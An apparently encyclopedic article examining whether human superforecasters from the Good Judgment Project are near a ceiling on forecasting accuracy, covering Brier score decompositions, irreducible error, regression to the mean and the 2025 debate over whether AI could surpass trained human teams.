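# Superforecasters and the question of a human ceiling in forecasting

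## The claim of a human ceiling and the tournaments cited against it

Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events with unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, where entrants assign probabilities to future events and organisers score them once the outcomes are known. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project (GJP), a University of Pennsylvania team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. GJP won a tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. Its questions covered topics such as leaders losing office, clashes in the East China Sea and the price of oil. Each year, GJP named roughly the top 2% of its volunteers superforecasters. Their scores have since been used as evidence about how accurate forecasts of world affairs can get and whether the best forecasters are already close to the limit.

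### The 2025 exchange

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue that human forecasters are already close to the ceiling. The essay, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, discusses forecasting in only a few lines. Narayanan and Kapoor write that machines far outperform people at chess largely because people are slow, and that speed matters in few real tasks. In many other areas they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning error that nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and they place human performance "essentially near that limit". They name two such areas, forecasting and persuading people to act against their own interest. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

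That prediction compares AI with trained humans, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". An AI that beats the average volunteer therefore would not refute it, and arguably neither would one that beats the best individual. The AI would have to beat a trained team that uses some software. Narayanan and Kapoor do not list the tools, but a program that averages the team's forecasts presumably counts. They also admit that the prediction is hard to state exactly, since they are unsure how much to allow for small human failings such as poor calibration. They derive it from their general view of human abilities and offer no tournament data to show where the limit lies.

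The AI Futures Project, a California research group, answered the claim of a human ceiling later in 2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had become widely known that year for AI 2027, a scenario in which, as Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) summarised it, AI agents overtake people at virtually every task within two years. The group accepts that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place that limit at the human level. They argue that there is no single human level, because the most skilled person in a village of 100 loses to the most skilled person in a city of a million, and better tools and methods raise the record further.

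They apply this to forecasting by listing limits that were later passed. Someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at professional pundits, someone in 2010 at individual superforecasters, and someone in 2020 at teams of superforecasters without software. They also point to modelling tools such as Squiggle and to better aggregation, the combining of many forecasts into one, which they credit to the public forecasting site Metaculus and date to around 2015. The dates are loose. There were no superforecasters in 2010, because GJP picked the first group after the 2011–12 season. It put them in teams for the next season, and its statisticians were already working on aggregation. Several steps spread over decades in the reply happened within GJP in about two years.

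The reply's writers think there is "probably some room to improve", but they concede that it may not be much and agree that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well. In a footnote, they add that the limits of forecasting are so poorly understood that they could lie anywhere, including exactly where forecasters stand now. They object that Narayanan and Kapoor gave little evidence either way. The two pieces are therefore closer on forecasting than their titles suggest, and the reply mostly leaves open whether a run of broken records is evidence of how much room remains.

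### How a tournament pins a forecast down

Most political predictions cannot settle such a dispute, because nobody can mark them right or wrong. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, depending on context. A pundit whose prediction fails can also claim that the event almost happened or that it will still happen.

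Forecasting tournaments make predictions specific enough to score. The organisers write each question with a deadline and a rule for settling it. One question in the Good Judgment Project's first year asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign, lose an election or confidence vote, or otherwise vacate office before 1 January 2012. Forecasters enter a probability between 0% and 100% and can revise it at any time until the question closes. The organisers then compare each day's forecast with what happened.

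Tetlock had already scored about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists for his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, and found that they had trouble outperforming even simple statistical models. But he had to promise them anonymity, and there were no public winners or losers, so the study measured how experts forecast when they had little at stake. A claim about a ceiling concerns how well people *can* forecast, which a contest comes closer to measuring.

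### The ACE tournament and the first superforecasters

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US Director of National Intelligence, ran the contest. Intelligence analysts routinely make probabilistic forecasts, and *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) cites as background a 2011 National Academy of Sciences report that urged systematic records of their accuracy. IARPA had already invited bids in 2010, and its call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program*, set out the rules. Every team would get the same questions, about 100 a year, on politics, war, economics and technology. Each team would recruit its own forecasters and choose how to question them and combine their answers. IARPA would then score one combined forecast per team, averaged over the whole time each question was open.

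IARPA measured teams against a plain average of forecasts from a separate control group. It wanted them to improve on that average by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. The contest therefore ranked methods of combining judgments. It was not designed to find the best individual forecaster in the world, and superforecasters were a by-product of one team's strategy for winning.

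Five teams entered. The published papers describe them all as university-based, but IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page lists only two universities, George Mason and the University of California, Berkeley, among its five prime contractors. GJP worked under a joint contract with the universities of Pennsylvania and California. IARPA stopped funding the other teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, and GJP continued for two more years against control groups, intelligence analysts and preset benchmarks. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that GJP had collected more than a million forecasts on over 500 events by the end.

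The tournament questions were not a random sample of future events. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that the project's organisers picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. This choice affects any claim about a ceiling, because adding a hundred questions on whether the sun will rise would lower everyone's average error, including the unavoidable part. The time horizon matters too. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, with a range of 2 to 418 days. A ceiling is therefore specific to a set of questions, a time horizon and a body of information.

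The ordinary forecasters whom GJP's papers compare with superforecasters were educated volunteers keen enough to spend months forecasting, not a random sample of the public. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that GJP recruited them through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political tests. The first year began with 2,246 people, of whom 1,593 stated probabilities directly and 653 traded in prediction markets, where the price of a contract on an event serves as the probability. About five in six were men, and nearly two-thirds had some postgraduate training. IARPA had ruled out paying for accuracy, so GJP paid everyone who answered enough questions a flat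 $150 for the first year and used leader boards to encourage competition.

GJP also ran experiments inside the contest. It randomly assigned volunteers to twelve conditions, which combined different kinds of training with different ways of working: alone, alone but able to see the crowd's forecasts, in a team, or trading in a market. At the end of the first year it took the five best performers from each condition and formed five elite teams of 12. These 60 people, out of 2,246, were closer to the top 3% than to the "top 2%" usually cited. They also may not have had the 60 best scores overall, since the sixth-best person in a strong condition may have outscored the fifth-best in a weak one.

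GJP then repeated the selection each year. Tetlock and Mellers had asked other experts beforehand whether it would work and got contradictory replies. Some expected lucky winners to slip back towards the average, while others expected talent and talented team-mates to improve their results further. New superforecasters received the title and gifted team-mates at the same time, so their later scores reflect both their ability and the effects of this treatment.

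### What the scores measure

IARPA judged the teams by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. For a yes/no question this gives a number between 0 and 1. The original version of the score, which the GJP papers use, adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no". On a yes/no question the two errors are always equal, so the total is exactly double and the scale runs from 0 to 2. (The longer version also copes with questions that have three or more possible answers.)

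A forecaster on the Berlusconi question might have given a 75% chance that he would leave office in time. He left in November 2011, so the error was 0.25, and the score on the 0–1 scale is its square, 0.0625. The 0–2 scale also counts the squared error on the 25% given to "no", which is another 0.0625, for a total of 0.125. If Berlusconi had stayed in office past the deadline, the scores would have been 0.5625 and 1.125.

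| Forecast that he leaves | He leaves: 0–1 scale | He leaves: 0–2 scale | He stays: 0–1 scale | He stays: 0–2 scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.5625 | 1.125 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The 0–1 and 0–2 scales are easy to mix up, and people close to the project have done it. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues write out the 0–2 formula for a 60% forecast on whether Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would fall, but they give the possible results as 0.16 and 0.36, which are the scores on the 0–1 scale. The formula as written gives 0.32 and 0.72.

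Because forecasters can revise their forecasts, the score for a question is the average of their daily scores. Someone who holds 60% for the first half of the Berlusconi question and 90% for the second half scores 0.16 a day and then 0.01 a day, which averages to 0.085 on the 0–1 scale. Someone who reached 90% a month earlier would do better with the same final answer. The score therefore rewards responding quickly to news as well as being right at the end.

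The Brier score is also "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 75% likely. Reporting 75% gives an expected score of 0.1875 on the 0–1 scale, while reporting 90% worsens it to 0.21, because the rare misses add so much to the score. Other proper rules penalize bold misses more or less severely. Mellers and colleagues reran the analyses in their 2014 paper with two of them, the logarithmic and the spherical, and their main results held.

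A single Brier score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% happen. Discrimination, which the GJP papers often call resolution, is how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not. If 40 of 100 questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all, and scores 0.24 on the 0–1 scale. A second forecaster gives 70% to 50 of the questions, of which 35 turn out "yes", and 10% to the other 50, of which 5 do. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a better score of 0.15 by discriminating between the questions.

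The arithmetic behind this is a standard breakdown of the score:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

Variability is 0.24 here. It depends only on how often "yes" occurs in the question set, so no forecaster can change it. Both forecasters have zero calibration error. The second has a discrimination of 0.09, which lowers the score from 0.24 to 0.15. Perfect foresight would give a discrimination of 0.24 and a score of zero. The 2025 argument is essentially about how far below 0.24 anyone could bring the score with the available information.

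Calibration is the easier of the two to fix, because a formula can stretch or shrink a forecaster's probabilities without any new information about the world. That may be why Narayanan and Kapoor class poor calibration as a minor human limitation. But if an AI beat human teams only by being better calibrated, the two camps could still disagree about whether it had beaten them *meaningfully*.

### Two readings of the same scores

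Some error is unavoidable. In September 2011, for example, an ACE question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. GJP's best forecasters began at about 20%, the historical rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman, caught working illegally in South Korean waters, stabbed a coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass. The trained teams scored 1.44 on the 0–2 scale, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Nothing in the public record in September pointed to the stabbing, so a low forecast was probably the right one.

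One such case cannot show how much of the total error is of this kind. Irreducible error is more usefully defined as the expected error that remains after the best possible use of all the information available when the forecast is made. Narayanan and Kapoor trace it to randomness in events, but it can also come from facts hidden from the forecaster, such as a minister's secret plan to resign. The ceiling is the accuracy at which only irreducible error is left, and a forecaster's headroom is the gap between their current accuracy and that ceiling. Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2014 that "No one knows how much further improvement is possible in geopolitical forecasting".

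The average tournament scores don't show how close the best human forecasters are to the ceiling, so they can't be used to predict how far an AI could surpass them. Suppose, with invented numbers on the 0–1 scale, that ordinary volunteers average 0.20 and teams of superforecasters 0.12. If the ceiling is at 0.04, the teams have covered only half the distance from the volunteers to the limit, and an AI could beat them by as much as they beat the volunteers. If the ceiling is at 0.11, the teams have nearly reached it, and an AI could beat them by at most 0.01.

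## What a gap between forecasters can show about the limit of accuracy

Since lower Brier scores are better, a ceiling on accuracy is a floor under the score. For a single yes/no question, a little algebra gives the floor. Let p be the best probability that the available information supports, and f the forecast. With probability p the event happens, and the forecaster scores (1 − f)² on the 0–1 scale. Otherwise the forecaster scores f². The expected score is

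p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can reduce p(1 − p), the irreducible error, because it does not depend on the forecast. A better forecaster could remove the other term, (f − p)², which is the squared distance between the forecast f and the best available probability p. For example, someone who answers 60% when the evidence supports 80% has an expected score of 0.20, of which 0.16 is irreducible and 0.04 is avoidable. A tournament score averages both terms over all the questions and days.

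Irreducible error is 0.25 when the evidence supports a probability of 50%, 0.09 when it supports 90% and about 0.01 when it supports 99%. The dispute about a ceiling is therefore largely about how often the evidence would let an ideal reader be nearly certain. Organisers can't measure this, because they see only whether an event happened, not the probability that the evidence supported. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) derives the same kind of split for every strictly proper score, including the logarithmic one, and each version contains the same unknown probability.

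### Murphy's decomposition and what it leaves joined

The standard breakdown of the Brier score into calibration error, discrimination and variability goes back to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who in 1973 called them reliability, resolution and uncertainty. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) explains that uncertainty is the score of someone who knows only how often "yes" occurs and gives that figure every time. This is easy to mistake for irreducible error, but good forecasters improve on that score, and the irreducible error is an unknown distance below it.

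The breakdown groups questions by the forecast they received. The variance of the outcomes then splits into variance between the groups, which is discrimination, and variance within them. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out this step in a few lines. A calibrated forecaster's score is the variance within the groups.

That remainder has two sources, which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, separate. Take a pile of questions to which a forecaster gave 70%, and suppose that 70% of the events happen. Calibration is perfect, but the pile may be a mixture, with evidence supporting 95% on half of the questions and 45% on the other half. The forecaster scores 0.21 on the pile. Someone who could tell the two halves apart would expect about 0.15. The difference of 0.06 is the "grouping" loss, the cost of treating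 different cases as alike. Over all questions:

Brier score = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible error

The last two terms add up to Murphy's variability minus discrimination. Tournament records give that total but not the size of each term, and the position of the ceiling depends on those sizes.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe an extreme case in which a forecaster says 50% on every question, although the evidence supports 90% on half of them and 10% on the rest. Half of the events happen, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but following the evidence would cut 0.16 from the forecaster's Brier score of 0.25.

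Good calibration doesn't show that the remaining error is chance, because a model that lumps unlike cases together can also be well calibrated. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) discusses a model by Bakshy and colleagues that predicted how widely posts would spread on Twitter. The model's predictions matched the outcomes almost perfectly on average, but it explained only about a third of the variation between individual posts. Martin and colleagues infer that at least part of the rest is chance, which is probably true, though the calibration doesn't show it. Their own model, which used unusually rich data, still explained less than half of the variation, but it did better than any earlier model they knew of, so some of the error that Bakshy's model left was probably avoidable.

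Even Murphy's three terms must be interpreted carefully for the ACE tournament. Merkle and Hartman point out that the questions had little in common, so which outcome counts as the first alternative is arbitrary, and the choice changes the measured calibration and discrimination. Suppose that 20 of 100 events happen and a forecaster says 20% every time, so discrimination is zero. If half of the questions are reversed, for example to ask whether a leader will stay instead of leave, and 10 of the 20 events fall in that half, the same forecaster says 20% on 50 questions and 80% on the other 50. The Brier score is still 0.16, but variability rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and discrimination from zero to 0.09, although the forecaster knows no more than before. Merkle and Hartman propose averaging the terms over many possible labellings.

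### Two worlds with the same scores

The gap between two forecasters' scores doesn't show how much the better one can still improve. Suppose two calibrated forecasters score 0.18 and 0.10 on the 0–1 scale, on questions where half of the events happen. The weaker one says about 76% or 24% on each question, and the better one says about 89% or 11%. If the best available information supports either 90% or 10% on every question, the best possible score is 0.09, and the better forecaster could improve by only 0.01. If it supports 99% or 1%, the best possible score is about 0.01, and the better forecaster could improve by about 0.09.

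| | Evidence supports 90% or 10% | Evidence supports 99% or 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker forecaster's score | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Better forecaster's score | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Calibration error of both | 0 | 0 |
| Floor | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Better forecaster's headroom | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The better forecaster misses for different reasons in the two worlds. In the 90% world, she misjudges which way the evidence points on only about one question in 60, and nearly nine in ten of her misses are bad luck. In the 99% world, she misjudges the evidence on about one question in ten, and those mistakes cause more than nine in ten of her misses. But a miss affects the score in the same way whatever its cause. The gap of 0.08 and the perfect calibration are the same in both worlds, so neither shows where the ceiling is.

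In some fields, researchers can measure the floor on error directly. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) notes that 55% accuracy would be remarkable for predicting whether a stock will rise from its past returns, but dreadful for predicting the movement of the Earth. The paper proposes a measure called completeness, which is the share of a naive guess's avoidable error that a model removes. If the naive guess is 50% on every question, the better forecaster above is 94% complete in the 90% world and 62% complete in the 99% world.

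Computing a model's completeness requires knowing the floor, which is the error that even an ideal model would leave. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate it from repeated observations. When many people have valued the same lottery, the floor is the error left by the best single prediction for that lottery. By this measure, a leading theory of how people value lotteries was 95% complete, while the best of their models of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete. The method needs many observations of each case, but a question such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by January 2012 comes up only once.

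Good scores can still rule out some possibilities. If a third forecaster with the same information reliably scored 0.05, that would rule out the 90% world, because 0.05 is below its floor. But no number of failed attempts to beat 0.10 would rule out the 99% world, since everyone who tried might have missed the same clues. Yan and Rahal (2024) go further in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* and argue that nobody can know whether all the avoidable error has gone. They seem right that this can't be proved, although a long run of failures by very different methods would still be some evidence that it has.

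### Which questions, how far ahead, and with what information

The evidence may justify forecasts of 99% on one set of questions and barely 60% on another, so no single ceiling applies to all forecasting. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's reply, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that salary caps and player drafts keep sports teams evenly matched, which makes their games hard to predict. In one study of sports, prediction markets beat a guess of 50% on every game by 0.04 Brier points, apparently on the 0–1 scale. The professional forecasters of the site Metaculus beat the same guess by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions, which they could not have done if the limit for sports had applied to geopolitics. But the comparison doesn't show that the professionals are more skilled than the sports markets or closer to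 their own limit.

The limit of accuracy also depends on the time horizon. Yan and Rahal observe that it is easier to predict how somebody will vote at the next election than three elections from now. The wording of a question can change the limit too, because *whether* somebody will have a child is easier to predict than *when*.

More information can lower the floor even when the event stays the same. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) use the example of a forecaster who must give the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. Before either toss, the right answer is 25% and the floor is 0.1875 on the 0–1 scale. After seeing the first toss, the forecaster should say 0% if it was tails and 50% if it was heads, which lowers the average floor to 0.125. After seeing both tosses, the forecaster knows the outcome and the floor is zero.

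They also describe a forecaster who hears about two tosses, only one of which is in the pair that counts, and treats both as relevant. This forecaster has the same useful information as someone who sees just the first toss, and so has the same floor of 0.125, but scores 0.25, which is worse than saying 25% every time. A large gap between two people can come entirely from one reacting to irrelevant news, even if both have the same useful information.

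A tournament that scores people every day combines many such floors. By the last week of an ACE question, much of the relevant information was often public. Martin and colleagues call the use of early results "peeking", as when someone predicts a film's total takings after its opening weekend, and distinguish it from prediction before the process starts. An average ACE score includes both. Two teams could be equally good months ahead and still differ because one checked the news more often. The gap would then be evidence of avoidable error in updating, but not of the limit on long-range forecasts.

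The limit of accuracy also depends on which information counts as available. If both coins have already landed under a cup, the outcome is no longer random, but anyone who cannot lift the cup still faces a floor of 0.1875. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado likewise split irreducible error into a part due to hidden facts and a part due to chance, which would remain even if the forecaster knew those facts. Hidden facts would support the prediction about AI in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute as well as chance would, as long as they stay hidden from the AI too.

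### Why "X% better" depends on the baseline

The gap between the two imagined forecasters can be correctly measured in several ways. The better forecaster has 44% less error than the weaker one (0.10 against 0.18) and more than twice the skill, measured as improvement on a guess of 50% (0.15 against 0.07). If only error above the floor is counted, the better forecaster has 89% less in the 90% world and 47% less in the 99% world.

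The choice of questions changes the percentage too. Suppose the organisers add an equal number of coin flips, on which both forecasters say 50% and score 0.25. Their average scores become 0.215 and 0.175, and the better forecaster's advantage falls from 44% to 19%. IARPA's targets for ACE were percentages of this kind, so a team that met them had outperformed the control group on those questions.

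Goel, Reeves and colleagues found in 2010 that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on American football and 6% on film takings, measured by root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error). Reeves takes such results as a sign that the simple models may already be near the limit. Alexander replies that in football the market's gain over the model was half as large as the model's own gain over a cruder one, which took account of which team was at home but not how good either team was. This makes the market's contribution sound substantial, but neither comparison measures how far forecasts are from the lowest achievable error, because a gain can be large relative to earlier gains even when little further improvement is possible.

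### Four versions of the ceiling claim

The claim that forecasters have reached the ceiling can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence to refute it.

| Claim | What would refute it |
| --- | --- |
| Typical people are at the ceiling | Superforecasters reliably beat them |
| Single superforecasters are at the ceiling | Teams or pooled forecasts reliably beat the best individuals |
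| Pooled elite teams are at the ceiling | A better pool, a market or an AI reliably beats the teams |
| No reasoner could do better than the best forecasts so far | Any reasoner, using any public information, reliably beats them |

A skill gap between two forecasters shows the least that the weaker one could improve, but not how much the stronger one could. In the example with scores of 0.18 and 0.10, the weaker forecaster could improve by at least 0.08, however close the stronger one is to the limit. This holds only if the gap is larger than luck would produce and both forecasters answered the same questions on the same days with access to the same information. Even then, the lead of superforecasters over ordinary volunteers refutes only the claim that typical people have reached the limit, which neither side in the 2025 dispute defends.

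If the information is fixed, the claim that an elite team has reached the ceiling implies that no possible reasoner can beat it. This doesn't follow if another reasoner can take in more information. Twelve people might make the best possible use of everything they have time to read, but a machine that read every local newspaper would know more. Whether the team was at the ceiling then depends on what "available" information means. If it means everything published, the team was never at the ceiling, since the newspapers were there to read. If it means what the team could realistically have read, the team may have been at its ceiling, and the machine has a different one. I expect much of the argument over any future AI victory to be about which definition to use.

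Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is closest to the one about elite teams, since they compare AI with trained teams that use simple tools. But they say that people are *near* the limit, which is harder to refute than saying that people are at it. If an AI beat such teams by 0.002 on the 0–1 scale over thousands of questions, it would show that the teams had some room to improve, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably answer that the lead is not meaningful. A lead of 0.05 would be much harder to dismiss. Neither side has said how large a lead, between those two figures, would be enough to refute the claim.

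### The argument from past improvement

The AI Futures Project lists supposed limits that forecasters later passed, and infers that the present best will probably be beaten too. It compares belief in a human ceiling to learning that the fastest person runs at 25 mph and concluding that this must also be the speed of light. It adds that evolution never selected people for making accurate probability forecasts, so there is no particular reason for human ability to have stopped exactly at the limit of accuracy.

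This is a good argument against the common mistake of concluding that nobody could do better because nobody has. People who drew that conclusion in the past would have been wrong several times. The argument also leaves those who believe in a human ceiling with something to explain. The limit of accuracy depends on how much evidence exists about future events, while human skill depends on brains, training and effort, so there should be some reason if the two nearly coincide.

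One possible explanation is that there is only a modest amount to know about forecasting world events, and a careful person can learn most of it. Evolution did not select anyone for noughts and crosses, yet most adults can learn to play it perfectly. The running comparison assumes that forecasters, like runners, are far below the limit. We know independently from physics that light is vastly faster than any runner, but nobody has a comparable measurement of how good forecasts could be.

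A more serious problem is that records keep being broken even near a limit. Suppose, with invented numbers on the 0–1 scale, that the floor is 0.10 and successive records are 0.20, 0.15, 0.125 and 0.1125, with each gain half the size of the last. If the pattern holds, records will be broken forever, and anyone who predicts that the current best will be beaten will always be right. Yet after the fourth record, all future gains total 0.0125, a quarter of the first gain. Another history with the same number of broken records might run 0.20, 0.17, 0.14 and 0.11 and have plenty of room left. The argument relies on the number of broken records, but what matters is the size of the gains, which the AI Futures Project does not give.

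Equal gains can't continue for long either, because a Brier score cannot fall below zero. Three more steps of 0.03 would take the second history from 0.11 to 0.02, leaving too little room for a fourth. The earlier gains also came from different sources, such as finding talented people, putting them in teams and combining their forecasts better. Each source can run out, so the next gain depends on finding a new one. AI may well be a new source, but past gains from other sources are weak evidence for how much it will add.

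The evidence would favour Narayanan and Kapoor if, on comparable questions and horizons, each new method added less than the one before, and very different methods, such as larger teams, markets and AI systems, levelled off at about the same score. The methods need to differ because any one of them can stall because of its own limitations. Yan and Rahal expect accuracy to rise as relevant information accumulates, but not always smoothly, so a plateau may end when a useful new source of data appears. An AI that had learned mainly by imitating human forecasts might also level off near human accuracy, even if the ceiling were much higher.

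If AI forecasts kept improving by similar amounts well past the accuracy of the best human teams, that would support the AI Futures Project's view. A combination of human and AI forecasts that was clearly more accurate than either alone would also support it, because neither the humans nor the AI could then have reached the limit of accuracy possible with their combined information. This would be true even if the AI never beat the humans on its own.

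Alexander proposes a version of this test in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). If AI reaches the level of the best humans and then levels off, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right, and if it keeps improving, they are wrong. He expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. The test is sensible, but its result depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. The Metaculus-based scores in his later post use a logarithmic transformation, so equal gains in score need not mean equal reductions in error. Progress that looks like a straight line on such a scale could be shrinking gains on the Brier scale. He concedes that the transformation could in theory hide the signal he is looking for, though he thinks most of the distortion falls below the range he discusses.

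He also points to chess, where computers first beat the human champion in 1997 but would have lost if they had started a pawn down. They can now start about 2.4 pawns down and still win, though by his account progress toward the third pawn has been somewhat slower than it was for the first two. The best human players were evidently some way from perfect play when computers passed them. But chess involves no chance or hidden information, so its unavoidable error is zero and a player can always benefit from seeing further ahead. Forecasters may not benefit from greater skill in the same way, because they may run out of evidence.

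## How far superforecasters beat ordinary forecasters, and for how long

GJP chose its first superforecasters for their high scores in the first year, so some of them may just have been lucky. The scores they earned afterward therefore matter most.

### The size of the gap

In the tournament's second year, 60 superforecasters and about 880 other volunteers gave probabilities for questions from a pool of 114. Mellers and colleagues (2014) break down the average Brier scores by how early or late people made their forecasts while a question was open. The scores below use the 0–2 scale and cover questions that stayed open for at least a month.

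| Group in the second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people working alone took until the last week of a question to become as accurate as superforecasters were in the first week. The fairest comparison is with trained volunteers in ordinary teams, because superforecasters also worked in teams. Superforecasters' lead over that group shrank from 0.15 in the first week to 0.09 in the last, but grew as a percentage from 38% to 56%.

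The gap did not come from other forecasters getting worse. In the first year, on different questions, untrained people working alone scored 0.44 in the first week and 0.31 in the last, while trained teams scored 0.35 and 0.19.

Ordinary volunteers did much better than chance. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues calculate that someone who gave every answer the same probability would have scored 0.53 over the 199 questions of the first two years. The figure is above 0.50 because some questions had three or more answers. The study's 743 forecasters, who did not include the superforecasters, averaged 0.30. They were on the right side of 50% on three-quarters of the days, compared with 47% for guessing.

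Other published figures differ, mostly because they describe different people. Tetlock's slides, *How much better can we get*, give about 0.39 for a typical forecaster and about 0.14 for superforecasters. The typical score is probably worse than 0.30 because the 743 were a committed group who had taken part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts. The slides also give about 0.67 for a dart-throwing chimpanzee, the average score for naming probabilities at random. That is worse than 0.53 because random probabilities are sometimes close to 0 or 1 and wrong.

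Tetlock explains the score of 0.14 as giving about 74% to events that happened and 26% to events that did not. The arithmetic is right for a forecaster who is always on the correct side of 50% and never very sure, but a forecaster that reliable should be more confident. A calibrated forecaster with the same score would typically say about 92% and be wrong about one time in 13, which better describes what a good forecaster does.

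*Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, instead gives 0.14 as the second-year score of the best single volunteer. A group's average score cannot equal its best member's on the same questions, so the two figures must come from different questions, different years or different ways of averaging. The 2014 paper's scores are a safer guide to the group's performance.

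### Luck and regression to the mean

If 1,000 people each call ten coin tosses, about 11 of them will get nine or ten right. If those 11 try again, they will get about five right on average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and checking for it is the standard test of whether a good record was luck.

A forecaster's score mixes skill and luck, so the slide should be partial. For a group that led the field in one year,

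expected lead next year = r × lead this year

where r is the correlation between people's scores in the two years. (Leads are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread.) If scores are all luck, r is 0 and the lead disappears. If they are all stable skill, r is 1 and the lead remains.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues' 2015 paper, *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, reports that superforecasters' performance was expected to regress toward the mean but did not, two years in a row, over hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics.

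Tetlock and Gardner's book gives two more figures that are often cited with this claim. Forecasters' scores in successive years had a correlation of about 0.65, and about 70% of superforecasters kept the title from one year to the next. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, repeats both figures to answer the objection that superforecasters were just lucky.

The group could avoid regressing to the mean even though nearly a third of its members lost the title, because some members can move further above the cutoff while others fall below it. The cutoff is also arbitrary. Alexander points out that Tetlock gave a name to the top sixty forecasters, and that nothing suggests a natural break between them and the rest. Someone just inside the top 2% is barely different from someone just outside it, so a person can lose the title through a small change in skill or luck.

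The 70% still needs explaining, because a correlation of 0.65 would not normally produce it. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% lead the average by about 2.4 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.65, their lead would shrink to about 1.6 the next year, and only about 27% of them would reach the top 2% again. If scores were pure luck, 2% of them would. For 70% to return through stable skill alone, the correlation would have to be about 0.95.

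The published figures are much more consistent with each other if something improved the superforecasters' scores by about as much as regression to the mean would have worsened them, roughly 0.85 standard deviations. Their average would then stay the same, individuals would still move up and down, and around 60% to 70% would keep the title. The obvious possible cause is joining an elite team, which each of them did on becoming a superforecaster.

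This model is simplified. Superforecasters answered more questions than other people, so luck affected their averages less. The correlation among them may therefore have been higher than 0.65, though it is unlikely to have been as high as 0.95. All 60 joined elite teams, so GJP could not settle the question by comparing them with a matched group of equally high scorers who stayed in ordinary conditions.

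The project's 2015 paper concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created", and Mellers told Luckbox that picking them and forming the teams was "our best, strongest intervention". Kokotajlo takes the persistence of superforecaster status as a sign of real skill. That is reasonable, since luck alone would have kept about one person in the group instead of about 40. But some of the persistence probably comes from the teams, so the 70% figure overstates how stable people's own ability was.

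### Persistence without the elite teams

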